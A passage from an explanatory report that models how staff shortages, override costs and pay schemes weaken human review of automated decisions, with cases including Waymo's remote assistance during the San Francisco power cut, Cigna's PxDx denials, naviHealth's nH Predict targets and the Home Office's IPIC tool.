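The staffing example gives every claim the same amount of time and ignores what happens after a reviewer misses an error. Bartolucci and Vivo's model includes both the choice of how long to check and the work that missed errors create. They start with the probability that an output still contains an error after a check of length *r*:

*p*(*r*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞)e^(−*κr*)

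In this formula, *p*₀ is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, *p*∞ is the share with errors that no amount of checking would reveal, and *κ* is how quickly the reviewer finds the rest. The insurance example uses *p*₀ = 2%, *p*∞ = 0 and *κ* = 0.3 per minute.

Reviewers cannot detect some errors, such as the averaged incomes in Michigan's fraud cases. If 3 of the insurer's 12 daily errors were of this kind, ten reviewers would miss 4.5 errors a day and six would miss 6.1. The four extra reviewers would then catch 1.6 more errors a day instead of 2.1.

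Missed errors can also return as complaints or corrections, which the same team has to handle. The average human time per output is therefore the time for the check plus *p*(*r*) times the average time for a repair. Time spent on repairs leaves less for checking, so reviewers miss more errors and have more repairs to make. If every missed error comes back and takes two hours to fix, the eight reviewers have only 4.1 minutes per claim for checking and miss 3.5 errors a day instead of 2.8. Six reviewers have about 2.5 minutes per claim and miss 5.8 instead of 4.1.

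Repairs also make the work less predictable, which lengthens the queue. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour to review, but in 15% of cases an error gets past review and takes more than two further hours to repair. The average falls to 51 minutes. Yet if the manual team was busy half the time, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it. In this example, AI shortens the wait only if the manual team was busy more than about 76% of the time, because the time saved then outweighs the unpredictability.

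The model also explains why a sensible reviewer would check less when the queue is long. Each extra minute on one claim delays all the claims behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the reviewer can estimate the risk of an error, *π*, from a quick look and then chooses the checking time that minimises

*θr* + *Kπ*e^(−*κr*)

where *θ* is the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time and *K* is the cost of a missed error. The first term grows with a longer check and the second shrinks. The reviewer should stop when another minute would cost more than it saves, and should not check at all if the risk is below *θ*/(*κK*).

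Suppose a missed error costs the insurer £500. On a quiet day, a reviewer's minute costs £1, so claims with less than a 0.67% risk of error go through unchecked. On a busy day, a minute costs £3 because of the delay to other claims, and the threshold rises to 2%.

| Risk of error in the claim | Best checking time on a quiet day | Best checking time on a busy day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 minutes | None |
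| 5% | 6.7 minutes | 3.1 minutes |

In the full model, the loss from each minute of checking depends on the queue, which in turn depends on how long reviewers spend checking. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky outputs more common in a numerical example, the queue grew and the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers would then accept an output with a 30% chance of being wrong without a careful check, even though more outputs needed one.

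These reviewers are minimising the total cost, so they are neither careless nor affected by automation bias. But the quality of the result depends on how accurately they estimate the risk and the cost of a missed error. If *K* leaves out the harm to a customer whose valid claim the insurer rejects, they will check too little even by the model's own standard.

According to Bartolucci and Vivo, AI can relieve an overloaded team only if reviewing and repairing an AI-assisted task takes less human time, on average, than doing the task by hand, and if enough of the tasks go through the AI.

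If the insurer's staff took eight minutes to assess a claim by hand, 600 claims would take 80 hours. With the software, the six-minute checks and two-hour repairs take 64 hours in total. Eleven reviewers have 66 hours, so they can keep up if the software handles nearly nine-tenths of the claims. Eight reviewers have 48 hours and cannot keep up even if it handles all of them. If the insurer left customers to sort out the errors themselves, the software would look better because the insurer's records would omit the repair time, which customers would still have to spend.

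This is a model, not field evidence. Bartolucci and Vivo chose their example numbers for illustration, and they treat the reviewers as a single pool of attention, although real teams often depend on a few senior people. The model shows that a shortage can lead to less thorough checking without anyone making a mistake, but not how often this happens. The software company that doubled its output saw more approvals without comment as the load grew, which fits the model but also fits fatigue. To test the model, an organisation would have to record how long reviewers spend on each output and track which approved ones are later sent back.

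### How many robots can one person supervise?

Some operators wait for a machine to ask for help, so their workload depends on how often it asks. Researchers call the number of robots that one operator can supervise the fan-out. If a robot works alone for *N* minutes and then needs *I* minutes of help, the fan-out is

*N* / *I* + 1

A robot that needs one minute of help after every 42 minutes alone gives a fan-out of 43. While the operator helps one robot, the other 42 carry on working. This works only if each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the one before.

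A later version of the formula corrects for waiting by adding the average time *W* that a robot spends waiting for the operator's attention:

*N* / (*I* + *W*) + 1

With two minutes of waiting, the fan-out drops from 43 to 15. The correction is still rough, because *W* depends on how many robots the operator has. A company that measured waiting times with ten robots per operator could not safely use those times to plan for forty.

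These formulas can be applied to driverless taxis. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. If all the cars were on the road, each could need at most one minute of help for every 42 minutes it drove alone, and at that limit the agents would be busy all the time. To keep the agents' utilisation at 80%, each car would have to drive alone for about 53 minutes per minute of help.

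The real margin may be much larger, since some cars are always charging or parked. It may also have changed since then. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* later put the fleet at over 3,800 vehicles, which would mean 54 per agent if Waymo had hired no more agents.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator wrote to refused to say how often their cars ask for help, so outsiders cannot work out how busy the agents are.

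Waymo's agents respond to requests from the car but do not monitor it continuously, and the car can reject their advice. They therefore do not protect against mistakes the software makes with high confidence. Their answers can also be wrong. The senator's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an agent. The report does not say whether the agent was short of time.

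### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but their requests came in a spike. The agents fell behind, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

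Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages to the state regulator. Its spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, a news site, that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline. The county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) notes in its summary of a public hearing that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

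A ratio of 43 cars per agent can work on a normal day because cars get stuck at different times and in different cities. During the power cut, hundreds of cars had the same problem at once. If 800 cars each asked one question within ten minutes, and each answer took a minute, the agents would have 800 minutes of work. Seventy agents could do only 700 minutes of work in that time, even if no other car needed them. These numbers are hypothetical, since Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how many agents were on duty that evening.

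Queueing theory can account for some clustering of requests. In an approximation that Bartolucci and Vivo describe, the average wait at 80% utilisation rises from 4 service times to 12 if the gaps between requests are five times as variable (measured by *c*²). But once requests arrive faster than agents can answer them, the average wait is no longer stable, and the queue grows until demand falls or more agents are added.

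Stuck cars also blocked each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, freeing one car may require moving another first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. An agent who answers requests in order may spend a minute on a car that another car is still blocking.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). The two are not entirely separate, because the number of staff that managers need to provide depends on how often the software makes the cars request help. Waymo's director of product management said at the hearing that the company could increase remote assistance to match demand, but it evidently could not do so fast enough on the night of the power cut.

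### Four ways to deal with overload

On the night of the power cut, Waymo paused its service in the area and directed its cars to pull over. It later said it could now staff major incidents better, but would not say how many people it had added. It also updated the software to give cars information about power cuts and make them cross dark intersections more decisively, so they should send fewer requests.

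Similarly, the insurer can add staff, slow the intake of claims, cap the total review time it takes on, or check fewer claims. The table compares these options for a day with eight reviewers, leaving out repairs and assuming every claim is equally risky.

| Response | Claims settled per day | Checking time | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 600 | 4.8 minutes each | 2.8 |
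| Add two reviewers | 600 | 6 minutes each | 2.0 |
| Limit intake to 480 claims, or cap the load at 48 hours | 480 | 6 minutes each | 1.6 |
| Check 480 claims at random and let the rest through | 600 | 6 minutes for 480, none for 120 | 4.0 |

Adding staff keeps the service going, but each extra error caught takes more work as the team grows. Going from six reviewers to eight adds about 10 hours of work for each extra error caught, and going from eight to ten adds about 14. New reviewers also take time to recruit and train, so adding staff cannot help with a one-evening surge unless the company already has people on call.

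Naito argues that hiring only delays a shortage of reviewers if the load keeps growing by a percentage every year. The insurer's twelve reviewers have 72 hours. A load of 60 hours would exceed that in just under two years if it grew by 10% a year, and in 3.7 years if it grew by 5%. He applies the argument to fields such as patents and peer review, where anyone can submit as much as they like. An insurer has a limited number of customers, so it may be able to hire fast enough.

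Slowing the intake works immediately, but some people have to wait or go without the service. If the insurer accepts 480 claims a day and customers keep sending 600, it will have a backlog of 600 after a five-day week. A limit is therefore better suited to a short surge, or to outputs that nobody urgently needs. Naito gives the example of the preprint server arXiv, which in 2026 limited each person to two submissions a month. A per-person limit like this restrains the growth in submissions instead of just delaying them.

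A load cap limits the minutes of checking instead of the number of outputs, which matters when difficulty varies. On a day when claims need 8 minutes each, an intake limit of 480 claims would let in 64 hours of work, while a 48-hour cap would stop at 360 claims. Naito suggests estimating the load from features a computer can count, such as the pages, claims and references in a patent application, so that nobody has to read it first. Submissions above the cap would have to wait.

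Naito's simulation suggests that this would keep the load within capacity for a median of three years longer than supporting reviewers alone would. In most runs, the advantage disappeared if the effect on load faded within about six years. He assumed ranges for the inputs, and he presents the cap as a way to gain time, not a permanent solution. Countable features can also mislead, since a short application may be the hardest to judge.

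Checking fewer claims costs nothing extra and delays nobody, but it leaves 120 claims a day unchecked. On the assumed curve, this is worse than giving all 600 claims a shorter check, because staff catch the most errors in the first few minutes of a check.

The ranking can reverse if each check begins with work that finds no errors. Suppose the reviewer needs three minutes to open the file and read the policy, and that a full six-minute check still catches 83% of errors. With eight reviewers, spreading the time evenly would miss 4.1 errors a day, while fully checking 480 claims would miss 4.0. With six reviewers, spreading the time would miss 8.4, because only 36 seconds of each check would go to looking for errors, while fully checking 360 claims would miss 6.0. An office with long preparation times may therefore do better to skip some checks than to rush them all, even if it picks the cases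 to check at random rather than by risk.

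## What does overriding a system cost, and who bears the cost?

The costs of overriding a system can deter reviewers from correcting errors they find, although the staffing calculations assumed that they correct every one. Some of these costs fall on people other than the reviewers.

| Cost of overriding | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|
| Time to verify the output and justify the override | The reviewer, and the employer who pays for the time |
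| Delay | The customer, patient or supplier |
| Blame if the output was right | The reviewer |
| A missed target | The reviewer, and sometimes the reviewer's manager |
| Harm from a wrong override | Whoever needed the correct output |

If she lets a wrong invoice through, the office loses the money, and possibly nobody connects the loss with her.

### When an override is worth its cost

Let *q* be the probability that an output is wrong, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong output, and *F* the loss from a wrong override. Let *c* be the cost of overriding, which the reviewer incurs whether or not the output was wrong. Accepting the output costs *qL* on average, and overriding it costs *c* + (1 − *q*)*F*. Overriding is therefore cheaper when

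*q* > (*c* + *F*) / (*L* + *F*)

With *L* = 100, *F* = 10 and *c* = 5, the threshold is 15/110, or 14%. If *c* rises to 30, the threshold is 40/110, or 36%. A reviewer who thinks an output has a 25% chance of being wrong should override it in the first case and accept it in the second. If *c* is greater than *L*, the reviewer should accept the output even when certain that it is wrong.

The formula assumes that overriding a wrong output corrects it. If the reviewer's replacement is also wrong half the time, overriding a wrong output prevents only half as much loss on average, and the first threshold rises from 14% to 25%.

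A staff shortage raises *c* by making reviewers' time more expensive. In the insurance example, a minute of that time costs £1 on a quiet day and £3 on a busy one. For a five-minute override, *c* therefore rises from 5 to 15 and the threshold from 14% to 23%, even if nobody fears being blamed.

Accepting more doubtful outputs is reasonable when overriding really does cost that much, but wasteful when most of the override cost, *c*, is the reviewer's fear. Suppose 100 outputs each have a 25% chance of being wrong. Overriding one takes 5 units of work, but the reviewer also fears a reprimand, which she counts as another 25 units. She accepts all 100, and the organisation loses 100 units on each of the 25 wrong ones, or 2,500 in total. Overriding all 100 would have cost it 1,250 units, with 500 for the work and 10 for each of the 75 correct outputs overridden.

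### When other people bear the loss

The threshold depends on the ratios of the costs, so a reviewer who felt a tenth of every cost would make the same decisions as the organisation. But the clerk might feel all of *c*, because it is her time, and all of *F*, because suppliers complain to her. If she feels only a tenth of *L*, her threshold is (5 + 10) / (10 + 10), or 75%, while the organisation's is 14%. She would then accept some invoices she thought were more likely wrong than right.

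If managers blame a reviewer for every missed error and never for a delay, she will instead override too often.

The organisation's own threshold can also be too high if customers or patients bear most of *L*. Paying reviewers to act in the organisation's interest would not correct that.

### Explaining only the rejections

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials about it through freedom of information requests. Its report *Automating the hostile environment* says that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have less time to correct a mistaken acceptance than a mistaken rejection.

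The rule on explanations raises *c* but not the cost of accepting. If an explanation adds 10 to *c* in the earlier example, the threshold rises from 14% to 23%. Requiring an explanation for acceptances too would bring it back to 14%, because the extra cost would be the same for either choice. But officials would have to write much more, and busy ones might paste in the same sentence each time. Choosing a reason for rejection from a short list would take less time.

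Privacy International asks what would stop officials from approving recommendations automatically when they face "punishing targets and casework backlogs". This is a reasonable worry, but the group doesn't report how often officials reject recommendations or how many accepted ones were wrong. When someone requested information about IPIC, the ICO, the UK's data protection and information regulator, allowed the Home Office to keep parts of the material secret.

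According to Eastern Eye (2024), the government says IPIC improves efficiency by guiding caseworkers on what to prioritise. That does not explain why caseworkers must give reasons only when they reject the tool's recommendations. The requirement could have a good purpose, since these explanations can show developers where the tool's rules go wrong.

Reviewers have even less freedom with a related tool, which recommends whether a migrant on bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. They can only accept or reject the recommendation, according to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK*. An automated "harm score" determines how long the person stays tagged. Privacy International complained to the ICO about both tools in August 2025 and asked it to order the Home Office to stop using them.

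### Targets tied to a prediction

In the United States, naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group, manages nursing home care for insurers. Its nH Predict tool estimates how many days a patient will need. The health news site STAT obtained internal documents on the targets for naviHealth's case managers. According to Ars Technica's summary, managers had to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. Those who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

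For a patient with a predicted stay of 16.6 days, a 1% margin is about four hours. *Denied by AI*, the reporters' entry for the Online Journalism Awards, calls the 1% an overall target, so short stays could perhaps offset a long one. If a case manager has 50 patients with that prediction, their predicted stays total 830 days. A 3% margin allows about 25 extra days across the whole group, and a 1% margin allows about eight. One patient who needs nine more days than predicted would exceed the 1% margin unless other patients left earlier than predicted.

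The missed target is part of *c*, and the case manager bears it. The patient bears most of *L*, by paying for care or leaving before recovering. One case manager told STAT that she lost her job for missing the target and for falling behind on the paperwork for her daily caseload.

The company denies that the predictions decide who gets coverage. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that nH Predict helps plan a patient's discharge and that its predictions "are estimates only". After families sued, UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it bases coverage on Medicare criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. The lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al Complaint* (2023), alleges that the company deliberately used the 1% target to limit employees' discretion.

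Both descriptions could be partly true. A medical director can apply the official criteria while the case manager who prepares the file is under pressure to match the prediction. But in one case Ross and Herman documented for STAT, a medical director cited the predicted 16.6 days in arguing that a patient no longer met the criteria, and the patient received a payment denial two days later. The records do not show how many patients would have stayed longer without the target. Estimating that would require comparing similar patients whose case managers did and did not have a target.

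### 1.2 seconds per claim

The insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check whether a test or treatment fits the diagnosis on the claim. If the codes don't match, a company doctor signs the denial. To override the system, the doctor would have to approve the claim anyway. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reviewed internal records showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

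A former Cigna doctor said of denying claims that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". According to former employees, doctors did not see the patient's records, so they had little basis for judging whether a denial was wrong. Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard of how fast they cleared PxDx cases. Opening a file would have made a doctor's figures worse, though ProPublica does not report that Cigna punished slow doctors.

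Cigna (2023) objected that the media had misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. In a longer statement, Cigna says it applies PxDx to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures after patients have had them, and automatically pays 94% of the claims. It says the software sorts claims by code and is not artificial intelligence. Doctors can appeal a denied claim or resubmit it with a different diagnosis code, and Cigna says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

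The 94% figure shows that the software approves most claims, but not how carefully anyone reviewed the other 6%. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, Cigna also says that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. The limit of 50 fits the former doctor's account, but individual review is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.2 seconds, unless the doctor only has to confirm that two codes do not match.

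Patients and their doctors bear much of the cost of a wrong denial. One patient, a physician, needed seven months and an outside reviewer to get Cigna to pay for a $350 blood test. Cigna says that most patients pay nothing extra, because doctors in its network should not bill them for a denied service, but the doctor then loses the money.

An internal document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. Suppose a claim is for $350, and a doctor at the insurer would need $20 worth of time to open the file and approve it. Approving a claim that the insurer did not owe costs it $350, so *F* is 350. Wrongly denying a claim costs the patient or the treating doctor $350, but it costs the insurer $350 only if they appeal, so at a 5% appeal rate the insurer loses $17.50 on average. Its threshold is (20 + 350) / (17.50 + 350), just over 100%, so opening the file would never be worthwhile if the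 insurer counted only its own costs. Counting the full loss to the patient or doctor gives a threshold of 53%.

This calculation is too harsh on the insurer if people appeal more often when a denial is wrong, or if many doctors simply correct the code and resubmit. Cigna says the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs, not to its own profits. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed the process, told ProPublica that it had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars" and increased the company's profits.

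Several patients sued. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the argument that an algorithm may decide medical necessity as long as a medical director pushes the button. It added that, on the patients' account, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the algorithm. A court takes the allegations as true at that stage, so this was not a finding of fact. The court did find that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx. The parties were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

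### Whether overrides improve decisions

Making overrides easier helps only if reviewers override the right outputs, and there is reason to doubt that they do. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research showing that people who see a system's predictions often still do worse than the predictions alone, and that some knowingly give up accuracy to keep control over the result. In a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which added to the racial gap in jailing. *F* is large in bail decisions because a wrong override can put someone in jail unnecessarily.

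But overrides can be worthwhile even when most of them are wrong. Take 100 outputs that each have a 20% chance of being wrong, with *L* = 100, *F* = 10 and *c* = 5. Overriding all of them corrects 20 errors and introduces 80, so accuracy falls from 80% to 20%. The total cost also falls, from 2,000 to 1,300, because each new error costs 10 while each corrected error would have cost 100. Accuracy counts all errors equally, so a study that finds overrides reduce accuracy has not shown that they do harm unless the errors are roughly equally serious.

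De-Arteaga and colleagues' own study is more encouraging about reviewers. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare hotline workers decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was high enough, the tool marked the call as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

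A technical fault then caused the tool to show some wrong scores. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers overrode the tool on 34% of the calls it marked for mandatory investigation, even though doing so required approval. When the fault had caused the mark, they overrode 43%.

The hotline workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the investigated calls with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the hotline workers recognised real risks rather than overriding at random. It may have helped that they didn't need a supervisor's approval to investigate a call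 with a low score.

The result doesn't show that requiring approval is harmless. Workers still investigated 57% of the calls that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, and the study has no comparison group of workers who could override the tool without approval. A mark was "wrong" if it differed from the one the tool should have displayed. The corrected score was still only a prediction, so an investigation may have been warranted even when the mark was wrong.

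The workers also had advantages that a short-staffed office might lack. They could look up the correct information in the county's records, had time to do so, and had made these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether people hired later would do as well. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, so the study provides less evidence about large errors.

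A shortage may even have encouraged overrides here. The county still investigated about 45% of calls after the tool arrived, probably because it was already investigating as many as its resources allowed. Overriding a mandatory mark meant one fewer investigation, whereas at naviHealth or the Home Office, accepting the system's output was less work. Whether a shortage makes staff more likely to accept a system's output therefore depends partly on which choice creates more work.

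### Stopping the whole system

If a faulty update makes errors common throughout a system, overriding outputs one at a time may not be enough. The organisation can switch the system off, but its staff then have to do the work by hand.

The insurer with 600 claims a day has eight reviewers, who have 48 hours a day between them. If handling a claim manually takes 20 minutes, they can handle 144 claims a day, and the other 456 have to wait. Experienced staff who took eight minutes, as in the earlier example, could handle 360. People who have spent years only checking the software's results may well be slower, and the office may no longer have the forms or screens for manual work. Handling all 600 claims at 20 minutes each would take 200 hours a day, or 34 people.

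After a five-day stop, 2,280 claims would be waiting. Switching the software back on would not clear them quickly, because the reviewers were already too busy to check a normal day's claims properly.

The insurer can weigh stopping the system against continuing in the same way that a reviewer weighs an override. Suppose a day's delay costs £50 per claim and a wrong decision costs £500. Stopping for one day with eight reviewers costs £22,800 in delays, as much as about 46 wrong decisions. If manual work has no errors, stopping is worthwhile only if the system would get more than 7.6% of the 600 decisions wrong. With 27 people, who could handle 486 claims, the threshold is 1.9%. A manager with few staff may therefore be right to keep a system running at an error rate that would lead a better-staffed competitor to stop it.

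Muney likewise told ProPublica that reviewing each PxDx rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors. If each review took five minutes, 300,000 denials over two months would take 25,000 hours to review, the work of about 78 full-time doctors.

But Cigna could also have stopped the denials without hiring anyone, by paying the claims. It had paid claims for a nerve damage test before adding the test to the PxDx list in 2014. It expected to deny 17,800 claims a year as a result and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Paying them all again would have cost that amount and required no extra reviews.

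Whether a short-staffed organisation can stop its system depends partly on what happens to the cases that nobody handles. An insurer can pay small claims without reviewing them and accept some losses, but an emergency call centre has to answer every call.

Stopping only part of the system also reduces the manual work. If the fault affects only dental claims, and these are a fifth of the total, 120 claims a day need manual handling. This would take the eight reviewers a combined 40 hours, leaving eight hours to check the other 480 claims, or one minute each. If the whole system has to stop, the reviewers can handle the 144 most urgent claims each day, provided someone can pick these out without reading all 600. The figure of 20 minutes per claim is also an assumption, which the insurer could test by timing its staff on a few dozen claims with the software switched off.

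## Can organisations reward people for checking a system that is nearly always right?

An employer can try to compensate reviewers for the time and trouble of checking and overriding a system by rewarding good results. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the system improves and errors become rare. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational employer may then delay adopting the AI, let it run unchecked, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It may do so even when a person and the better AI together would produce the best results.

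### Paying for correct results

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses a model from which the problem is easy to derive. A system gets a share *p* of its outputs wrong. The reviewer chooses how much effort *e* to put into each output, from 0 to 1, and the employer cannot observe her choice. In the simplest version, *e* is also the share of errors she catches. Her effort lowers her payoff by *e*²/2, and the employer pays her *R* for every correct result, whether or not she had to correct it.

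A result is wrong only if the system makes an error and the reviewer misses it, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *e*). Her average gain per output is therefore

*R*[1 − *p*(1 − *e*)] − *e*²/2

A little more effort raises her pay at a rate of *pR* and her cost at a rate of *e*. She stops where the two are equal, at *e* = *pR*. If *R* stays the same and errors become ten times rarer, she puts in a tenth of the effort.

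| System's error rate | *R* needed for an effort of 0.5 | Average pay per output | Errors caught in 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 500 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 5 |

The reviewer's effort is valued at only 0.125 units per output in every row. At an error rate of 0.1%, she catches one error in 2,000 outputs, so catching it takes 250 units of effort. Checking is therefore worthwhile overall if an error does more than 250 units of damage. But the employer pays her about 500 units for each of those 2,000 outputs, nearly all of which would have been correct without her, so it would agree to this only if an error cost it about a million.

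Few reviewers are paid per output, but appraisals and promotions based on error rates create a similar incentive. In the survey of bankers that American Banker reported, 27% named misaligned incentives as the greatest human risk.

*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption. It assumes that AI reduces the effort needed for passable work more than the effort needed for careful work. A firm must then offer a larger reward to get careful work, and it may prefer to offer a lower-paid job and expect only passable work. In the model, this can happen even when careful work would create more value.

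### How general the result is

Yin and colleagues also prove that, under any pay rule based only on which results are correct, the average payment needed to keep effort above a fixed minimum grows without limit as errors become rarer. This covers random spot checks, bonuses for reaching an accuracy target, and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. However, the guaranteed growth is much slower than in the table. As the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the lower bound on pay rises a hundredfold for rules that pay in proportion to correct results, but only threefold for the full range of rules, if the reviewer values every unit of money equally.

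The proof assumes that reviewers are rational and know the pay rule, the system's error rate and how much their effort helps. It also assumes that each additional unit of effort is more burdensome and helps less than the one before. Pay must not fall as the number of correct results rises, and it cannot be negative, which rules out fines.

The proof also requires one fixed pay rule to work at every error rate. An employer that can change the rule could in theory avoid this result. At an error rate of 0.1%, it could pay a bonus of about 824 for each block of 1,000 outputs without a mistake. The reviewer would again choose an effort of 0.5, and the average cost would be about 0.50 per output instead of 500. If errors became ten times rarer, the employer would need blocks of 10,000 outputs and a bonus ten times as large.

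But to award this bonus, the organisation would have to know whether all 1,000 outputs were correct, so someone would have to check them again. A reviewer who realised that she had let an error through early in the block would also have no financial reason to check the rest.

### Whether people really check less

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people make less effort when they have a better system. He paid 181 professional recruiters their usual hourly rate, plus up to $20 for accuracy, to assess 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications used data from an international skills survey, so he could compare the recruiters' decisions with the applicants' measured ability.

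Some recruiters received recommendations from an AI that was right about 85% of the time, and others from one that was right about 75% of the time. Other groups had a perfect AI or no AI. Dell'Acqua told recruiters how accurate their AI was and had them practise with it on eight applications. Recruiters had to click to open each part of an application, so he could record how much they looked at.

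Recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on applications, made less effort and were more likely to follow the recommendation automatically than those with the 75% system. The formula also predicts a drop in effort, of 40% if the error rate falls from 25% to 15% and the reward stays the same.

Dell'Acqua also found that recruiters with the better system made less accurate decisions, but this result is weaker. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reads the paper's results as 75.4% accuracy with the weaker system, 74.4% with the better one and 72.3% with none. Recruiters with the better system were also told that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while those with the weaker one were told that it had performed "well" and made "some". Collins doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy, but is more optimistic about the results for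 time and effort.

The experiment supports the idea that people check less as a system improves. But even the better system was wrong in 15% of cases, so the experiment does not test what people do when a system is wrong in only one case in a thousand.

### Paying for seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers to catch seeded errors, so that the reward no longer depends on how often the system fails by itself. The employer randomly selects a share *s* of tasks for which it already knows the answer, and makes the system show a wrong one. The reviewer gets a bonus *b* for each seeded error she corrects. If she cannot tell which tasks these are, she puts the same effort into all of them and chooses

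*e* = *sb*

If the employer seeds errors in 5% of tasks and pays a bonus of 10 for each one she catches, her effort is 0.5 whatever the system's own error rate. She catches half of the seeded errors, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per task. The employer still has to pay her basic wage and prepare the errors, but it no longer needs to offer a reward of 500 per correct result.

The bonus has to be larger when reviewers are overloaded. If a shortage makes effort three times as burdensome, the same bonus produces an effort of only 0.17. Restoring it to 0.5 would take a bonus of 30, or 0.75 per task on average, and even that would not give reviewers more time.

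The model leaves out reviewers who cheat by rejecting everything. They would catch every seeded error, so a real employer would also have to count wrong overrides.

Yin and colleagues have so far tested the scheme only on simulated reviewers who behave as the model predicts, so their results don't show how real people would respond. In one test, the scheme cut the cost of estimating an average from survey data by about 80% compared with other methods. In another, the simulated reviewers valued the bonus at only 25% to 75% of what the employer expected and made correspondingly less effort, but the scheme still outperformed the alternatives.

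Threat Image Projection at airports shows that an organisation can use seeded errors routinely. To measure how much it improves attention, researchers would need to compare similar screeners with and without it. In the life-support experiment, students became more careful after seeing the aid fail once, which is indirect evidence that seeded errors help. Seeding also makes errors less rare, which may weaken the rare-target effect.

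Organisations can use the results for more than bonuses. American Banker reports that the consultant Leigh Coney advises banks to insert errors periodically and share the detection results anonymously with the whole team. This would give reviewers some feedback on errors they missed.

### Paying for independent work

An employer could instead reward people for working out the answer themselves. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each one, participants saw an AI's answer and could accept it or classify the image themselves.

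One group earned 6p per correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The third also earned 3p, but could get a 6p bonus for solving images on which the AI was less confident.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus on less certain images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
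| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI but hardly changed accuracy. People in the second group often said they would solve an image themselves and then entered the same answer as the AI. This can happen honestly when the person and the AI are both right, but some participants admitted copying the AI's answer for the money. The targeted bonus helped most on images where people usually did better than the AI, raising accuracy from 50% to 57%.

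The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying the averages gives about 15 correct images in five minutes, compared with 16 without a bonus and 17 with a bonus on every image. An office with a backlog might reasonably prefer the faster groups, unless the extra errors were expensive.

### Keeping seeded errors hidden and harmless

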